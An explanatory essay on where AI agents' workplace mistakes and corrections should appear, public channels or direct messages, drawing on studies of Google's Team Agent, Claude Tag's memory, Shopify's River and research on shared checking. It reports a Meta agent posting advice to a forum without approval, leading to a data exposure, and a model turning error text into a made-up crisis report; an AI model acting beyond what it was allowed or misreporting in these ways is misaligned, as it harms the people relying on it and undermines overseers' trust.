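# Public Channels and Private Messages for AI Agent Errors and Corrections

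## What has to be decided when an agent makes a mistake at work?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks such as querying databases or changing code. Companies now run agents in their chat systems, code review threads and shared documents, where the agents post their results. When an agent makes a mistake, someone has to decide who should see the mistake and who should see the correction. Everyone at the company can read some of these spaces, while others include only one person and the agent. The choice affects how quickly people find errors and how much they learn from them. It may also embarrass someone or make colleagues more careful about what they say.

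In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed Google employees who shared their team chat with an experimental agent called Team Agent. One employee recalled that an engineering lead, writing in a channel the whole team could read, had told the agent to "stop talking". The agent sent the lead a private message that thanked them for the direct feedback and asked them to "take this offline instead of saying in public to me". The lead was impressed and posted a screenshot of the message to the group.

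Team Agent's polite private request to move criticism elsewhere is roughly what one would expect from its design. Google's developers had instructed it to adopt a friendly, social persona, and its functions included coaching people on how they communicate and nudging stray conversations out of the group chat. The employee who told the story concluded instead that the agent "has a feeling". That employee is a colleague of the lead, so the story is second-hand.

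The lead criticized the agent in public, the agent replied in private, and the lead then made the reply public too. No rule about agents appears in the account, and it isn't obvious which rule would have fitted. Many leads would have sent a private message to a junior engineer who was posting too much. Whether an agent should get the same courtesy depends on the purpose of that courtesy.

### Where an agent's messages can go

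Team Agent had its own account, which teams gave access to chat spaces, documents and bug trackers, much as they would for a new colleague. Commercial agents such as Anthropic's Claude Tag also work inside team chat. Typically, someone mentions the agent in a channel and gives it a task; that person is the requester. The agent reads the conversation and any files it has permission to open, runs searches, and posts an answer. Team Agent could also act without a request, for instance by filing a bug after a chat discussion. Each team's copy had its own memory. An agent's channel memory is the set of notes it keeps from a chat space and rereads in later tasks, so an old instruction or mistake can affect a new answer.

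The answer can have one of four audiences. Anyone in the organization can read and search a public channel, though outsiders can't. Only invited members can read a private channel. A direct message reaches just the people in that conversation, usually one person and the agent. The fourth, less familiar audience is a single person who sees a reply in a channel that the other members can't see. Slack tells its users that exchanges with an agent in a channel can be visible to every member or only to the person asking.

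A reply that only one person can see, though discreet, is a poor place for anything important. Slack's *chat.postEphemeral method*, the software function that sends such replies, requires the recipient to be active in Slack and a member of the channel, and even then does not guarantee delivery. The message disappears when the session ends, and nobody can recover it. Some other chat platforms lack the feature. For those, Chat SDK's *Ephemeral messages*, a guide for chat bot developers, describes two options, sending a direct message or sending nothing.

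Direct messages are hidden from colleagues, but the employer may still read them. GitLab, a software company whose staff all work remotely, avoids the term "private message" in its handbook because the owner of its Slack workspace can export direct messages and private channels. The company keeps all Slack activity for only 90 days, so even a public channel there would be a poor long-term record of an agent's mistakes.

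A message's audience is also easy to widen, as when the Google lead turned a direct message into a group one with just a screenshot. Shrinking an audience is much harder, because people can't unread a message. That is a reason to start small when the message is about a person. But when colleagues may already be using a wrong number, starting small lets them go on using it in the meantime.

Sometimes the agent itself picks the wrong audience. At Meta in 2026, an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The Information reported that the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer should have seen the reply. The answer was wrong, and after an employee acted on it, staff had access for almost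 two hours to company and user data they weren't authorized to view.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, stressed that the agent only answered a question, and that further checks by the engineer who acted on the answer would have prevented the incident. That is fair, but if the agent had replied in the intended place, the engineer who asked for the answer would have had a chance to catch the error before it misled anyone else. That engineer might still have shared the answer, since The Verge notes that it is unclear what they planned to do with it.

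### One wrong figure, four things to disclose

An agent's mistake involves at least four things that can each have a different audience: the error, the notice that it happened, the correction, and the later account of its causes. Whether to make each one public is a separate decision.

Suppose a regional sales manager asks an agent in a public channel for the third quarter's sales. The agent posts $4.8 million, but that includes $600,000 of orders that customers cancelled, so the right figure is $4.2 million. By the next morning, one colleague has copied the wrong figure into a forecast and another has put it on a slide. Then an analyst in finance spots the error.

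By this point, everyone in the channel can see the error, and so can whoever sees the forecast and the slide. The manager chose that audience by asking in a public channel, without considering that the answer might be wrong. If the manager had sent a direct message instead, the two colleagues who copied the $4.8 million figure from the channel would not have seen it there, and neither would the analyst who caught the error.

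The notice is a message that the figure is wrong and that people should stop using it. It can go out before anyone has worked out the right figure. It should reach everyone who relied on $4.8 million, but the analyst doesn't know who they are. A direct message to the manager would not reach the colleague with the slide.

The correction is the message or edit that puts the output right, here by giving the sales figure as $4.2 million, without the cancelled orders. A correction can arrive with no notice at all. Slack lets bots edit the messages they have posted, and under its *message changed* specification the new text replaces the old on readers' screens. Pylon's *Do edited broadcasts re-notify Slack channels?*, a help page for software that sends messages to many Slack channels at once, presents silent edits as a convenience because they don't disturb anyone. Silent edits are convenient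 for typos, but a silent edit to the sales figure leaves $4.2 million in the channel and $4.8 million on the slide, and the colleague who made the slide has no reason to look again. Deleting the message would be worse because deletion is permanent, as Slack's *Edit or delete messages* warns, and the next person to check how reliable the agent is would not find this mistake in the channel.

Somebody also has to correct the agent, or it may count cancelled orders again next quarter. The choice of channel can affect whether the correction works. To protect privacy, Google's developers kept one-on-one conversations out of the context that Team Agent used in group spaces. Under that design, the manager could explain the rule about cancelled orders in a direct message and get a good answer there, but the agent could still post the same wrong total in the channel. Giving the instruction in the channel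 or changing the agent's standing instructions would avoid this problem.

The account of what caused the mistake comes later, perhaps after a week. The causes might be that the sales database keeps cancelled and completed orders in the same table, that nobody told the agent which orders to count, and that the manager's word "sales" could have meant either total. The account may include customers' names or the full text of the manager's request, which are reasons to share it with fewer people than received the notice. But a team in another region that runs the same agent on the same table would want to read it. One solution is to write a detailed version for the people who will fix the problem and a short one for everybody else.

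### Who has something at stake

The sales manager who made the request wants the right number and probably doesn't want to be remembered for the error. It is debatable how far the manager is responsible for it. GitLab holds employees responsible for the accuracy of any content they share, however they produced it, and warns them against mentioning AI to hedge against errors. *Agent design*, Slack's guide for developers, recommends the label "on behalf of [user]" when an agent acts for someone, so that recipients know a human authorized the action. Both practices make it easier to find a responsible person, but they also attach a person's name to an agent's mistake. In the example, the agent posted the figure directly and the manager had no chance to check it first, so blaming the manager seems harsh. It would seem less harsh if the manager had pasted the figure into the slide.

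The agent's maintainer is whoever configures it and manages its access to data. Maintainers need to hear about failures, including dull ones that nobody would bother to report formally. A complaint in a public channel is easy for them to find, but it also shows everyone else there that their system failed. The reviewer is the person whose job is to check the output before others use it. In the example, nobody had that job, and the analyst ended up checking the output by accident.

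People who relied on the output have the strongest claim to a prompt notice, but they have little need to know whose fault the error was. They may also want to hide that they copied a number without checking it. A public notice can be more discreet for them because the colleague who used the figure in a slide can correct it without telling anyone. An analyst who went from person to person would have to ask who had used the figure.

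Onlookers neither asked for the figure nor used it. Some will learn that the agent mishandles cancelled orders, and others will lose a minute without learning anything useful. They will also see how people treat the manager, and may think about that before they next ask a question in the channel.

It is doubtful that the agent itself has anything at stake. Qadri and colleagues describe agents of this kind as having no experience and no stake in relationships. On that view, the lead's rebuke did not harm Team Agent, and the only reason to deliver it privately would be its effect on the people nearby.

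### Working in the open and criticizing in private

Two familiar office norms conflict here. Workers are expected to do work where others can see it, help with it and learn from it, but to criticize people in private. GitLab is a useful case because its public handbook includes both norms.

On the first point, GitLab asks staff to "avoid direct messages" for work because the sender may have picked the wrong person, nobody else can step in when the recipient is away, and others can't learn from the exchange. An employee who receives a work question by direct message may move it to a public channel, and the company supplies polite wording for this. Under this norm, the manager was right to ask the agent in public, and the analyst should answer there.

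The company's values page stated the second norm most fully. As of April 2025, GitLab told staff there to "give negative feedback in the smallest setting possible", preferably in a one-on-one video call. It also encouraged them to draw attention to their own mistakes so that others could learn from them. Employees can therefore admit in a public channel that they posted the wrong figure, but a colleague who criticizes them there for not checking it may be breaking the rules.

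The company has since replaced those values with three operating principles. *Add new operating principles page* (Pensworth, 2026) dates the new page 15 May 2026. GitLab's *Operating Principles* do not include the passage on private feedback, although the company says it did not replace the old values for being wrong. In August 2026, GitLab still listed "negative feedback is 1-on-1" as a principle on its communication page, and said employees should follow it when responding to a colleague who has sent them poor AI-generated content.

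GitLab reconciled the two by keeping disagreement in a public channel as long as it involved no direct feedback to a person. Sid Sijbrandij, its co-founder, said staff may discuss negative things publicly but may not give negative feedback in a large setting if a smaller one would do. Under this rule, a colleague would post "the figure is $4.2 million" in the channel and save "you should have checked it" for a call.

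That rule deals with much of the sales example and is probably the right place to start. But a bare correction of fact can still embarrass a manager whose name is at the top of the thread, because readers can draw their own conclusions even if the analyst offers no feedback. The rule also assumes that there is a person to speak to privately. The guidance on poor AI content covers material that a colleague chose to share, and an agent that posts on its own may have no such colleague behind it.

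The Google lead's "stop talking" was feedback on conduct, so the GitLab rule would have required a private conversation if the target had been human. The rule allowed one exception, for criticism of someone higher in the management chain, which could happen in a group to show that nobody is above feedback. One could argue for a second exception for agents, because they have no standing to lose and everyone in the channel benefits from knowing what the lead told the agent to do. But the people who configure the agent and give it tasks were also reading the channel, and the criticism could embarrass them.

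## Are more mistakes caught when the whole team can see the agent's work?

The argument for letting a whole team see an agent's work is that more people get a chance to notice mistakes. In the sales example, the analyst in finance caught the error in the $4.8 million figure only because the manager had asked for it in a public channel. The analyst also had to read the message, know enough about cancelled orders to see that the total was too high, and say so. An onlooker who misses any of these steps doesn't help correct the mistake.

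Agents can make a shared channel harder to follow. One of the Google employees whom Qadri and colleagues interviewed said that Team Agent spammed chat threads so much that they lost the focus of the team chat. Another had seen the agent at work in a channel with 1,500 members, few of whom were probably reading every message. Even fewer people have the knowledge to spot an error. Most of the manager's colleagues, for example, did not know that the database mixed cancelled orders with completed ones. People who do spot an error may not tell anyone else about it. For example, a programmer may close an agent's pull request, a proposed change to the code, without a comment.

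### Ten casual readers or one careful one

Let p be the probability that one reader catches a given error, which includes reading the message, recognizing the error and speaking up. A colleague who reads half of the agent's messages, recognizes 40% of the errors in them and mentions half of those has a p of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. That colleague misses the error with probability 1 − p. If n such readers act independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them catches it is:

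1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten readers each have an independent 10% chance of catching an error, together they catch 65% of errors. If each reader assumes that someone else is checking, and that chance falls to 2%, they catch 18%. A single requester who gets the answer in a direct message, and knows that nobody else will look at it, might check carefully enough to catch 50%, which is fewer than the ten attentive readers catch but far more than the ten inattentive ones.

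This is a little unfair to the channel, because the requester can read the channel too. The table adds the requester back in.

| Who sees the answer | p for each onlooker | p for the requester | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requester only | none | 0.5 | 50% |
| Requester and ten attentive onlookers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 83% |
| Requester and ten inattentive onlookers | 0.02 | 0.5 | 59% |
| Relaxed requester and ten inattentive onlookers | 0.02 | 0.2 | 35% |

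So inattentive onlookers do no harm by themselves. The public channel catches fewer mistakes than the direct message only if the requester also checks less carefully, and with these numbers the requester's p has to fall below about 0.39. The values of p are illustrative, and a real team's could be quite different.

The formula also assumes that the readers are independent, which they usually aren't. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, applies the same arithmetic to safety inspections: if one inspector finds 70% of faults, two should find 91% and three 97.3%. But Cymek warns that people who check the same thing are rarely independent, because they know about each other and may change how hard they work.

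Colleagues in an office also tend to lack the same information. Ten salespeople who have never heard of the cancelled orders will all miss the error, and adding forty more won't help, but adding one analyst from finance will. So the case for visibility depends less on the number of readers than on the chance that the right person is among them. If the manager had known that finance needed to check the figure, a direct message to finance would have worked just as well. A public channel is most useful when nobody knows in advance who has the missing fact.

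### Do people check less when others are checking?

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. The experiments that Cymek reviews suggest that this tendency can cancel out the benefit of a second checker. In two aviation studies, two-person teams detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a simulated chemical plant, people checked an automated system's decisions less often when they had a partner, and in one study the pairs together did not check significantly more than one person working alone.

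Cymek's own experiments were more encouraging. Participants searched simulated medical images for rare targets, either alone or as one of two inspectors working in sequence. When the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they spent less time searching, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. A second checker who slacks off somewhat is still worth having, at least when each person is explicitly assigned to inspect every image, though onlookers in a chat channel have no such assignment.

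An experiment with a robot more closely resembles reading an agent's output. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot made no mistakes in the first three rounds, then missed five defects in the fourth. Students who checked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, while those working alone found 4.2. In the formula, p fell from 0.84 to 0.66, so the share of missed defects roughly doubled.

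Both groups took their time and looked at almost the entire surface of the boards. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students working with the robot looked in the right places but paid less attention. If so, the number of people who have opened an agent's message would be a poor measure of how many have checked it. This loafing can also happen in private, since a requester who has received fifty correct answers by direct message may read the next one just as inattentively.

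At Meta, programmers can ask a whole team to review a code change instead of naming a person, which risks each member assuming that someone else will do it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial with 12,500 programmers. When programmers in one half of the trial asked only a team, the software also assigned one person at random from its three top-ranked reviewers. This cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%, and reviewers spent no less time on each change. The trial measured speed, so it doesn't show whether the assigned reviewers caught more errors.

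In *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) analyzed 66,318 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser. Changes sent to a group for review were less likely to break something that had previously worked than changes sent to an individual, with an odds ratio of 0.70. That would lower a 25% chance of breaking something to about 19%. Both kinds of request led to an average of 1.16 completed reviews, so extra reviews don't explain the difference. Kucera and colleagues suggest that people who choose a change from the group's queue may be better suited to it than a reviewer chosen by the author. That would fit the idea that visibility helps the right person find the error.

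This result calls for caution because the changes weren't assigned at random, and teams that rarely use group requests may simply work on riskier code. The study also left out changes that nobody had reviewed, so it would miss cases where everyone waited for someone else to do the review. Several of the Mozilla developers interviewed said their teams set up group requests so that a change can't go in until someone has approved it. An agent's sales figure needs no such approval, so if everyone in the channel ignores the message, the figure is still there for people to copy.

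Teams of AI agents have a similar problem. According to *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), they test for, discover and fix harms less often than single agents do. Making one agent responsible for safety brought the teams back to roughly the behavior of a single agent, and so did giving them a group chat, but a written safety document did not. It is unclear how far these results apply to people, but a human team can easily make both of the changes that helped by posting the figure where everyone can see it and naming one person who has to check it.

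### Who caught the errors at an X-ray beamline

Records of real work with agents can show who catches their errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) examined three sessions at a Brookhaven National Laboratory beamline, a station that directs intense X-rays at samples. Over more than 50 hours, one scientist guided a team of agents that mapped the structure of nanoparticle films. A lead agent translated the scientist's goals into tasks for four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analyzed the data, chose where to measure next, and produced plots and reports.

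The researchers kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents. They used a language model to find each correction and trace who had introduced the error, who caught it and who fixed it. Links between messages counted only if two of three separate passes by the model agreed on them. They found 87 corrections in the first session, 162 in the second and 143 in the third.

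Depending on the session, 59–68% of corrections involved at least two participants. A single participant introduced, caught and fixed the error in only 7–13% of corrections. The scientist caught 20% of the errors in the first session, 9% in the second and 18% in the third, while writing 16–19% of the messages. Two models from another company rechecked the corrections, and each confirmed about four fifths of them. Counting only the corrections that both models confirmed hardly changed the share involving at least two participants.

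The scientist often helped catch errors that showed up in the results rather than in the code. In the third session, the minimum distance between measurements was supposed to be 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed that the software had this setting. The scientist noticed in a plot that the measurements were still on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting had no effect, and one of the specialist agents corrected the code. The lead agent also caught the scientist giving it the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

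This is decent evidence that a second participant catches things that the first one misses, but it doesn't show whether a public channel is better than a direct message. The same scientist ran all three sessions, and the same number of people could see the agents' work in each. The logs also contain only the errors that somebody noticed. The scientist's 20% is a share of those errors, so we can't calculate p from it without knowing how many errors everyone missed.

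Many of the joint corrections in the beamline results happened between agents, and the one human was an expert who had set the goals and was watching the plots. The scientist therefore seems more like the careful requester in the table than a colleague scrolling past, so the results are compatible with either side of the argument about channels.

### The forum post at Meta

In the incident at Meta, a wrong answer reached a large audience because the agent posted it on a forum, when only the engineer who requested it should have seen it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) dates the incident to 18 March 2026. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* suggests that the employee who followed the advice was the one who had asked the forum for help.

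The Verge reported that the resulting data exposure lasted almost two hours, while ITPro reported over two hours. Meta classed it as a Sev 1 incident, the second-highest level on its scale. A Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

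It is hard to say how likely the engineer would have been to spot the error in a private draft. They had given the question to an agent, perhaps to save time or because they didn't know the answer, in which case their p may have been well below 0.5. If they had then passed the advice on in their own name, it could have been more convincing than the forum post, which had a footer labelling it as AI-generated. Meta's spokesperson said the employee knew they were dealing with a bot, so the label evidently wasn't enough to make them check.

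In principle, the forum also gave every other reader a chance to object. Neither The Verge nor The Decoder mentions anyone who did so before the employee acted, and neither explains how Meta discovered the exposure. Someone on the forum may have reported it, or a monitoring system may have detected it. The incident therefore doesn't show whether posting publicly helps get errors caught.

The incident shows the importance of timing, which the formula ignores. A public post becomes available to the person who would act on it at the same moment as the person who would object. Suppose one reader of the forum would spot the error, another would follow the advice, and each is equally likely to arrive first. The objection then comes too late half of the time, even though someone is certain to catch the error eventually. The agent's reply may also delay the objection by making the question look answered.

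With a draft, someone always checks the work before others act on it. This matters most for advice that people can carry out within minutes but can't easily undo, such as a change to who can access data. It matters less for the sales figure, which sat in the channel overnight and ended up in a forecast and on a slide that people could still correct. For a figure like that, a wider audience is probably more useful than a private check by a manager who doesn't know about the cancelled orders.

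### Errors that never appear in the channel

Even attentive readers can check only what an agent posts, which may differ from what it did. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines failures of this kind in a personal assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner through chat apps. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent failures, in which something was going wrong while every automated indicator showed no problem. They stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days.

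The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 automated checks raised no alarm during most of the incidents. Its owner discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that never arrived. The owner received the agent's messages privately and set aside half an hour a week to review them. Wu concedes that this owner may be unusually attentive. The finding supports reading the output carefully, but it doesn't show whether ten people would do this better than one.

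The 70% also doesn't mean that people are better than tests at finding errors in general, because the study covered only silent failures and so left out any problem that a test caught straight away.

One of the failures produced a message that looked normal. A malformed character had caused a request to fail, and the resulting error messages ended up in the notes that a language model was supposed to summarize. The model turned them into an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open AI models. There was no crisis, but the system sent the analysis to its owner in a routine digest. In a public channel, someone who follows Hugging Face might have doubted the story, but they would still have needed records of the model's input to find out where it came from.

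Readers had even less evidence to work with in the longest failure, in which backups to an external drive failed for 60 days. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's log. The system had been denying the backup job permission to use the drive. It had also been blocking Wu's diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that seemed to show nothing was wrong. More people in the chat would have made little difference unless one of them knew about this quirk of the operating system.

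Logs and tests can also mislead. Wu tested new checks by deliberately breaking what they were meant to protect. When one raised no alarm, Wu discovered that 67 of the automated checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. A review of 15 incidents found that the checks existing at the time would not have fully caught any of them, but that those added afterwards would largely prevent 13 from happening again. So whichever channel it uses, a team needs people to read the output, because they are more likely than tests to notice a new kind of failure, and tests, because they are better at keeping old failures from recurring.

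Posting the agent's entire log in the channel may not be enough for the team to catch its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), from Microsoft Research, reports that people overlook small but important errors in long records of an agent's work. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

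A short message with the right detail is likely to work better than a long log. If the agent had written that its $4.8 million figure included every order in the table, whatever its status, colleagues who knew about the cancellations could have seen the mistake immediately. The agent could also describe its work incorrectly, so the message should link to the database query the agent ran.

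## Does a public correction teach more than a private one?

Catching a wrong figure protects the people who would have used it, but whether the same mistake returns next quarter depends on who learns from the correction. What the agent learns and what the people in the channel learn have to be considered separately, because an agent can reread a note it saved months ago, while people have to notice, understand and remember the correction.

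### Where the agent keeps a correction

Suppose Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, reports last month's revenue without subtracting refunds, and an analyst replies "revenue excludes refunds". The reply may fix only last month's figure, because Claude Tag decides what to save, and Anthropic warns that it may not keep something a person mentions in passing. Anthropic suggests explicitly telling the agent to update its memory so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

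If Claude Tag does save the rule, who benefits depends on where the analyst gave it. The agent keeps notes for each channel, which it reads only while working in that channel, and notes for the company's Slack workspace, which it reads in every channel. It can add to the workspace notes only from a public channel. It keeps separate notes for each one-to-one direct message.

| Where the analyst gives the correction | Where Claude Tag saves it | Who benefits next week |
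| --- | --- | --- |
| Public channel | That channel's notes | Anyone who asks in that channel |
| Public channel | Workspace notes | Anyone who asks in any channel, public or private |
| Private channel | That channel's notes | Members who ask in that channel |
| Direct message | Notes for that conversation | The analyst, in that conversation |

So a correction in a public channel doesn't automatically reach the rest of the company. In July 2026, Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* described an earlier design in which the agent shared whatever it learned in public channels with the whole workspace. Now the agent has to judge whether "revenue excludes refunds" is a habit of the sales channel or a rule for everyone, so it helps if the analyst says which.

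A public correction can be useful even if the agent never saves it. According to Anthropic's *How it works*, Claude Tag reads the history of the channel it is working in and can search public channels, including ones it hasn't joined. While preparing a report for the marketing channel, Claude Tag could find the analyst's reply in the sales channel if it searched for the right words.

The limits on private channels protect confidential work. At launch, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) promised that the agent would not report from private channels, so a team planning layoffs can use it without its notes appearing elsewhere. But the limits also confine a general rule about refunds to the private channel where someone stated it.

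A direct message is the least effective way to teach the agent because the rule doesn't carry over to the channel, as is also the case with Google's Team Agent. Rules taught in a channel probably don't carry over to direct messages either, because Anthropic keeps direct messages outside the system of channel and workspace notes. A colleague who asks about revenue in a direct message may therefore get an answer that doesn't follow a rule the agent applies everywhere else.

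An analyst can teach the agent in public without exposing anyone's mistake. After finding a wrong figure in a direct message, the analyst can post "revenue excludes refunds" in a public channel and ask the agent to save it for the whole workspace, without naming the person who asked for the figure.

### When the correction is wrong

Anyone in a channel can change its memory. A salesperson who misreads an old slide could tell Claude Tag that revenue includes refunds. In a direct message, the mistake would affect only that salesperson's figures. In a public channel, the agent could save it as a workspace note and apply it in every channel the following week. A correction can also be right for one team and wrong for another. The team that budgets for card-processing fees may need revenue before refunds.

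People in the sales channel can see the salesperson's message and object to it, but people in other channels see only the resulting figures. To find the cause, they would have to ask the agent what it has saved, and few people will do that if the figure looks plausible. Members of a private channel can't add to the workspace notes, so they would presumably have to raise the problem in a public channel or ask one of the company's Owners, who can edit memory files as administrators.

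If the salesperson realizes the mistake and deletes the message, Claude Tag isn't notified and keeps the version it has already read, so the salesperson has to retract the rule in a new message. Anthropic's *Data lifecycle* adds that saved notes stay until someone deletes them.

Anthropic recommends having the agent review its memory regularly and suggests doing it weekly. That should help with notes about projects that have ended. It seems less likely to catch the refund rule, because the agent may have nothing to check the rule against. Someone from finance would spot it immediately, so it would make sense for a person who knows the subject to read the list too.

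### River, an agent that declines direct messages

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, doesn't let employees use its internal agent, River, in private. River works in Slack, where it writes code, runs tests and queries company data. When an employee sends it a direct message, River declines and suggests creating a public channel. In *Learning on the Shop floor*, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke (2026), compares this arrangement to an apprenticeship, in which people learn by being near the work. In one of his examples, a support engineer watches a backend engineer use River to find the right log query, and does the same the next day.

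Lütke wrote the post for Shopify's staff in May 2026. In the preceding 30 days, 5,938 employees had used River in 4,450 channels. River wrote about one in eight of the pull requests merged in the latest week. In a later 30-day period, Shopify counted 59,918 sessions in 5,170 channels, involving more than 7,000 people.

These numbers don't show how many people were watching. In Lütke's post there were about three channels for every four users, so many may be personal channels like his own, #tobi_river. More than 100 people react to threads and help with reviews there, but most employees' channels presumably have smaller audiences than the chief executive's.

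Shopify also improves River by looking through the conversations for useful patterns, such as a fix that took someone a long time to find, and writing them into River's prompts, default settings and skills. A skill is a file of instructions that the agent loads when it needs them. Lütke mentions a skill about the company's checkout data that twelve other teams later used.

Lütke reports that River's merge rate, the share of its pull requests that make it into the code base, rose from 36% to 77% over two months. Shopify did not retrain or replace the model in that time. Lütke credits the people who watched River work, noticed where it got stuck and wrote down the information it was missing.

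This is plausible, and a better model can't explain the rise. But Shopify had no comparison group of similar employees who used the same agent in private over the same two months. Such a group's merge rate might have risen too. River was fairly new, so its developers were probably still fixing early faults. Employees could have learned from their own failed requests which tasks to give it. Reviewers may also have grown used to River's code and approved it more readily, which would raise the merge rate without improving the code.

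Lütke's explanation also combines watching the agent with writing down the information it needs. A company could do much of that writing even if employees used the agent in private, by asking them to report where it got stuck or by mining their transcripts, although they might object to the mining. To isolate the effect of publicity, Shopify would have to give two groups of teams the same agent and the same way of updating its instructions, then let the teams in only one group see each other's threads.

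The 77% is also hard to reconcile with Shopify's other figures. Lütke reported that River opened 1,870 pull requests in the company's main code repository in one week, a rate of about 8,000 in 30 days. Shopify later counted 3,536 merged pull requests that River had coauthored over 30 days, which would be 44% of 8,000. The figures cover different periods and may count different things, so the 77% could still be right for the weeks it describes, but the exact number deserves little weight.

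### Advice from Anthropic and Slack

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends making new channels public within the company by default and recording decisions in channels, documents or meeting notes. The argument is mostly about what agents can read. An agent that can't see a team's decision to drop a project may keep suggesting work on it. Anthropic also prefers setting a few security boundaries around whole workspaces rather than deciding access for each document, which confuses both people and agents.

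In one of its examples, an engineering leader at Anthropic took over a team with a large backlog and set agents to work on it. At first, people reviewed every decision the agents made. Each week the agents also compiled a report that included "lessons & missteps", so that they would avoid repeating their mistakes. Over time, the leader gave the agents more complex code changes and spent less time guiding them.

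A weekly report is easier to follow than dozens of threads, especially for someone who has been away. But the agents can only include mistakes that somebody noticed, so a report like this would have missed the backups that failed silently for 60 days in Wu's system. Anthropic doesn't give figures on how often the listed mistakes recurred. The early reviews by people may have helped as much as the reports did.

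Anthropic makes an exception for sensitive interactions, which it suggests keeping between one person and the agent, in a direct message or in the separate Claude apps. People decide for themselves what counts as sensitive. These options mainly provide privacy from colleagues, since Anthropic stores transcripts of direct messages with Claude Tag, as it does for channel threads, and some business customers can read Claude Tag transcripts through a compliance tool.

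Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, an interview with Slack's chief product officer, Jaime DeLanghe, similarly recommends keeping channels public unless there is a specific reason to restrict them. It warns that agents can't see decisions people make in direct messages. It also argues that once a company has restricted access to its sensitive material, people use direct messages mostly because they dislike being seen in the middle of their work.

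DeLanghe acknowledges that Slack's early research found that public conversation did not turn into knowledge and that people still had to repeat themselves. DeLanghe expects agents to change this because they can make sense of far more messages than people can. That may well be right for agents, but Slack's finding casts doubt on the hope that colleagues will learn from a correction just because they can search for it.

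Anthropic sells the agent and Slack sells the channels, so both companies have a commercial interest here. Neither compares teams that worked in public with teams that worked in private. DeLanghe concedes that connecting how people use these tools to better business results still takes "a lot of leaps of faith".

### Learning from other people's failures

Colleagues who read a public correction have to learn from someone else's mistake. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, studied whether heart surgeons do this. They analyzed 6,516 operations that 71 surgeons in Massachusetts performed between 1999 and 2009, using a new technique for bypassing blocked arteries without stopping the heart. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in the hospital afterwards, which happened in about 3% of cases.

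For each operation, KC and colleagues counted the surgeon's earlier successes and failures and those of other surgeons at the same hospital. They estimated how each count related to the patient's odds of dying, adjusting for the patient's age and illnesses and for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals. The table shows their estimates as the change in those odds for each additional earlier operation.

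| Earlier operation | Change in the next patient's odds of dying |
| --- | --- |
| Surgeon's own failure | 19% higher |
| Surgeon's own success | 0.7% lower |
| Colleague's failure | 3.5% lower |
| Colleague's success | No detectable change |

Successes were about thirty times as common as failures, so their small effect adds up. Surprisingly, surgeons did worse after their own failures and better after their colleagues'. KC and colleagues explain this with attribution theory, which holds that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on lack of effort or ability. A surgeon who blames a death on bad luck has little reason to change anything, but may study a colleague's mistake to avoid repeating it.

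If people in offices behave similarly, onlookers could learn more from a public correction than the requester does. The sales manager may conclude that the database was badly organized, while a colleague who sees the same thread makes a note to specify which orders to count.

I would be the wrong reading, though, to treat the surgeons as a test of public correction.

KC and colleagues did not know what the surgeons had heard about each other's operations. A hospital may also change its procedures after a death, which would help every surgeon there, including those who never learned the details. The estimate for colleagues' failures is also shaky because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

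GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard ended the employment of Francesca Gino, third author of the surgeon study, after allegations of academic misconduct and fraud. The online project Many Co-Authors has invited all 143 of Gino's co-authors to explain where the data in their joint papers came from, but it does not vet their answers. None of this shows that anything is wrong with the surgeon study, but it does make independent evidence more valuable.

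Later research supports only parts of the pattern. In *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning*, Davis describes a study by Sunkee Lee and Jisoo Park of more than 300 heart surgeons in California between 2003 and 2018. The surgeons improved as their own failures accumulated, but after a certain point their performance declined. The decline started later for surgeons with elite training or certified expertise. So people can learn from their own failures, at least the first few, but this result doesn't show whether they learn more from their colleagues' failures.

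Lapre and Cravey (2022), in *When Success Is Rare and Competitive*, analyzed 21,487 Formula One results from 1950 to 2017. A teammate's win raised a driver's probability of winning the next race by 1.8%, whereas colleagues' successes had made no detectable difference to the Massachusetts surgeons. Lapre and Cravey point out that success is common in surgery and rare in racing. By that logic, a team would learn most from seeing the agent's errors if the agent is usually right, and from seeing the request that finally worked if the agent usually fails at the task.

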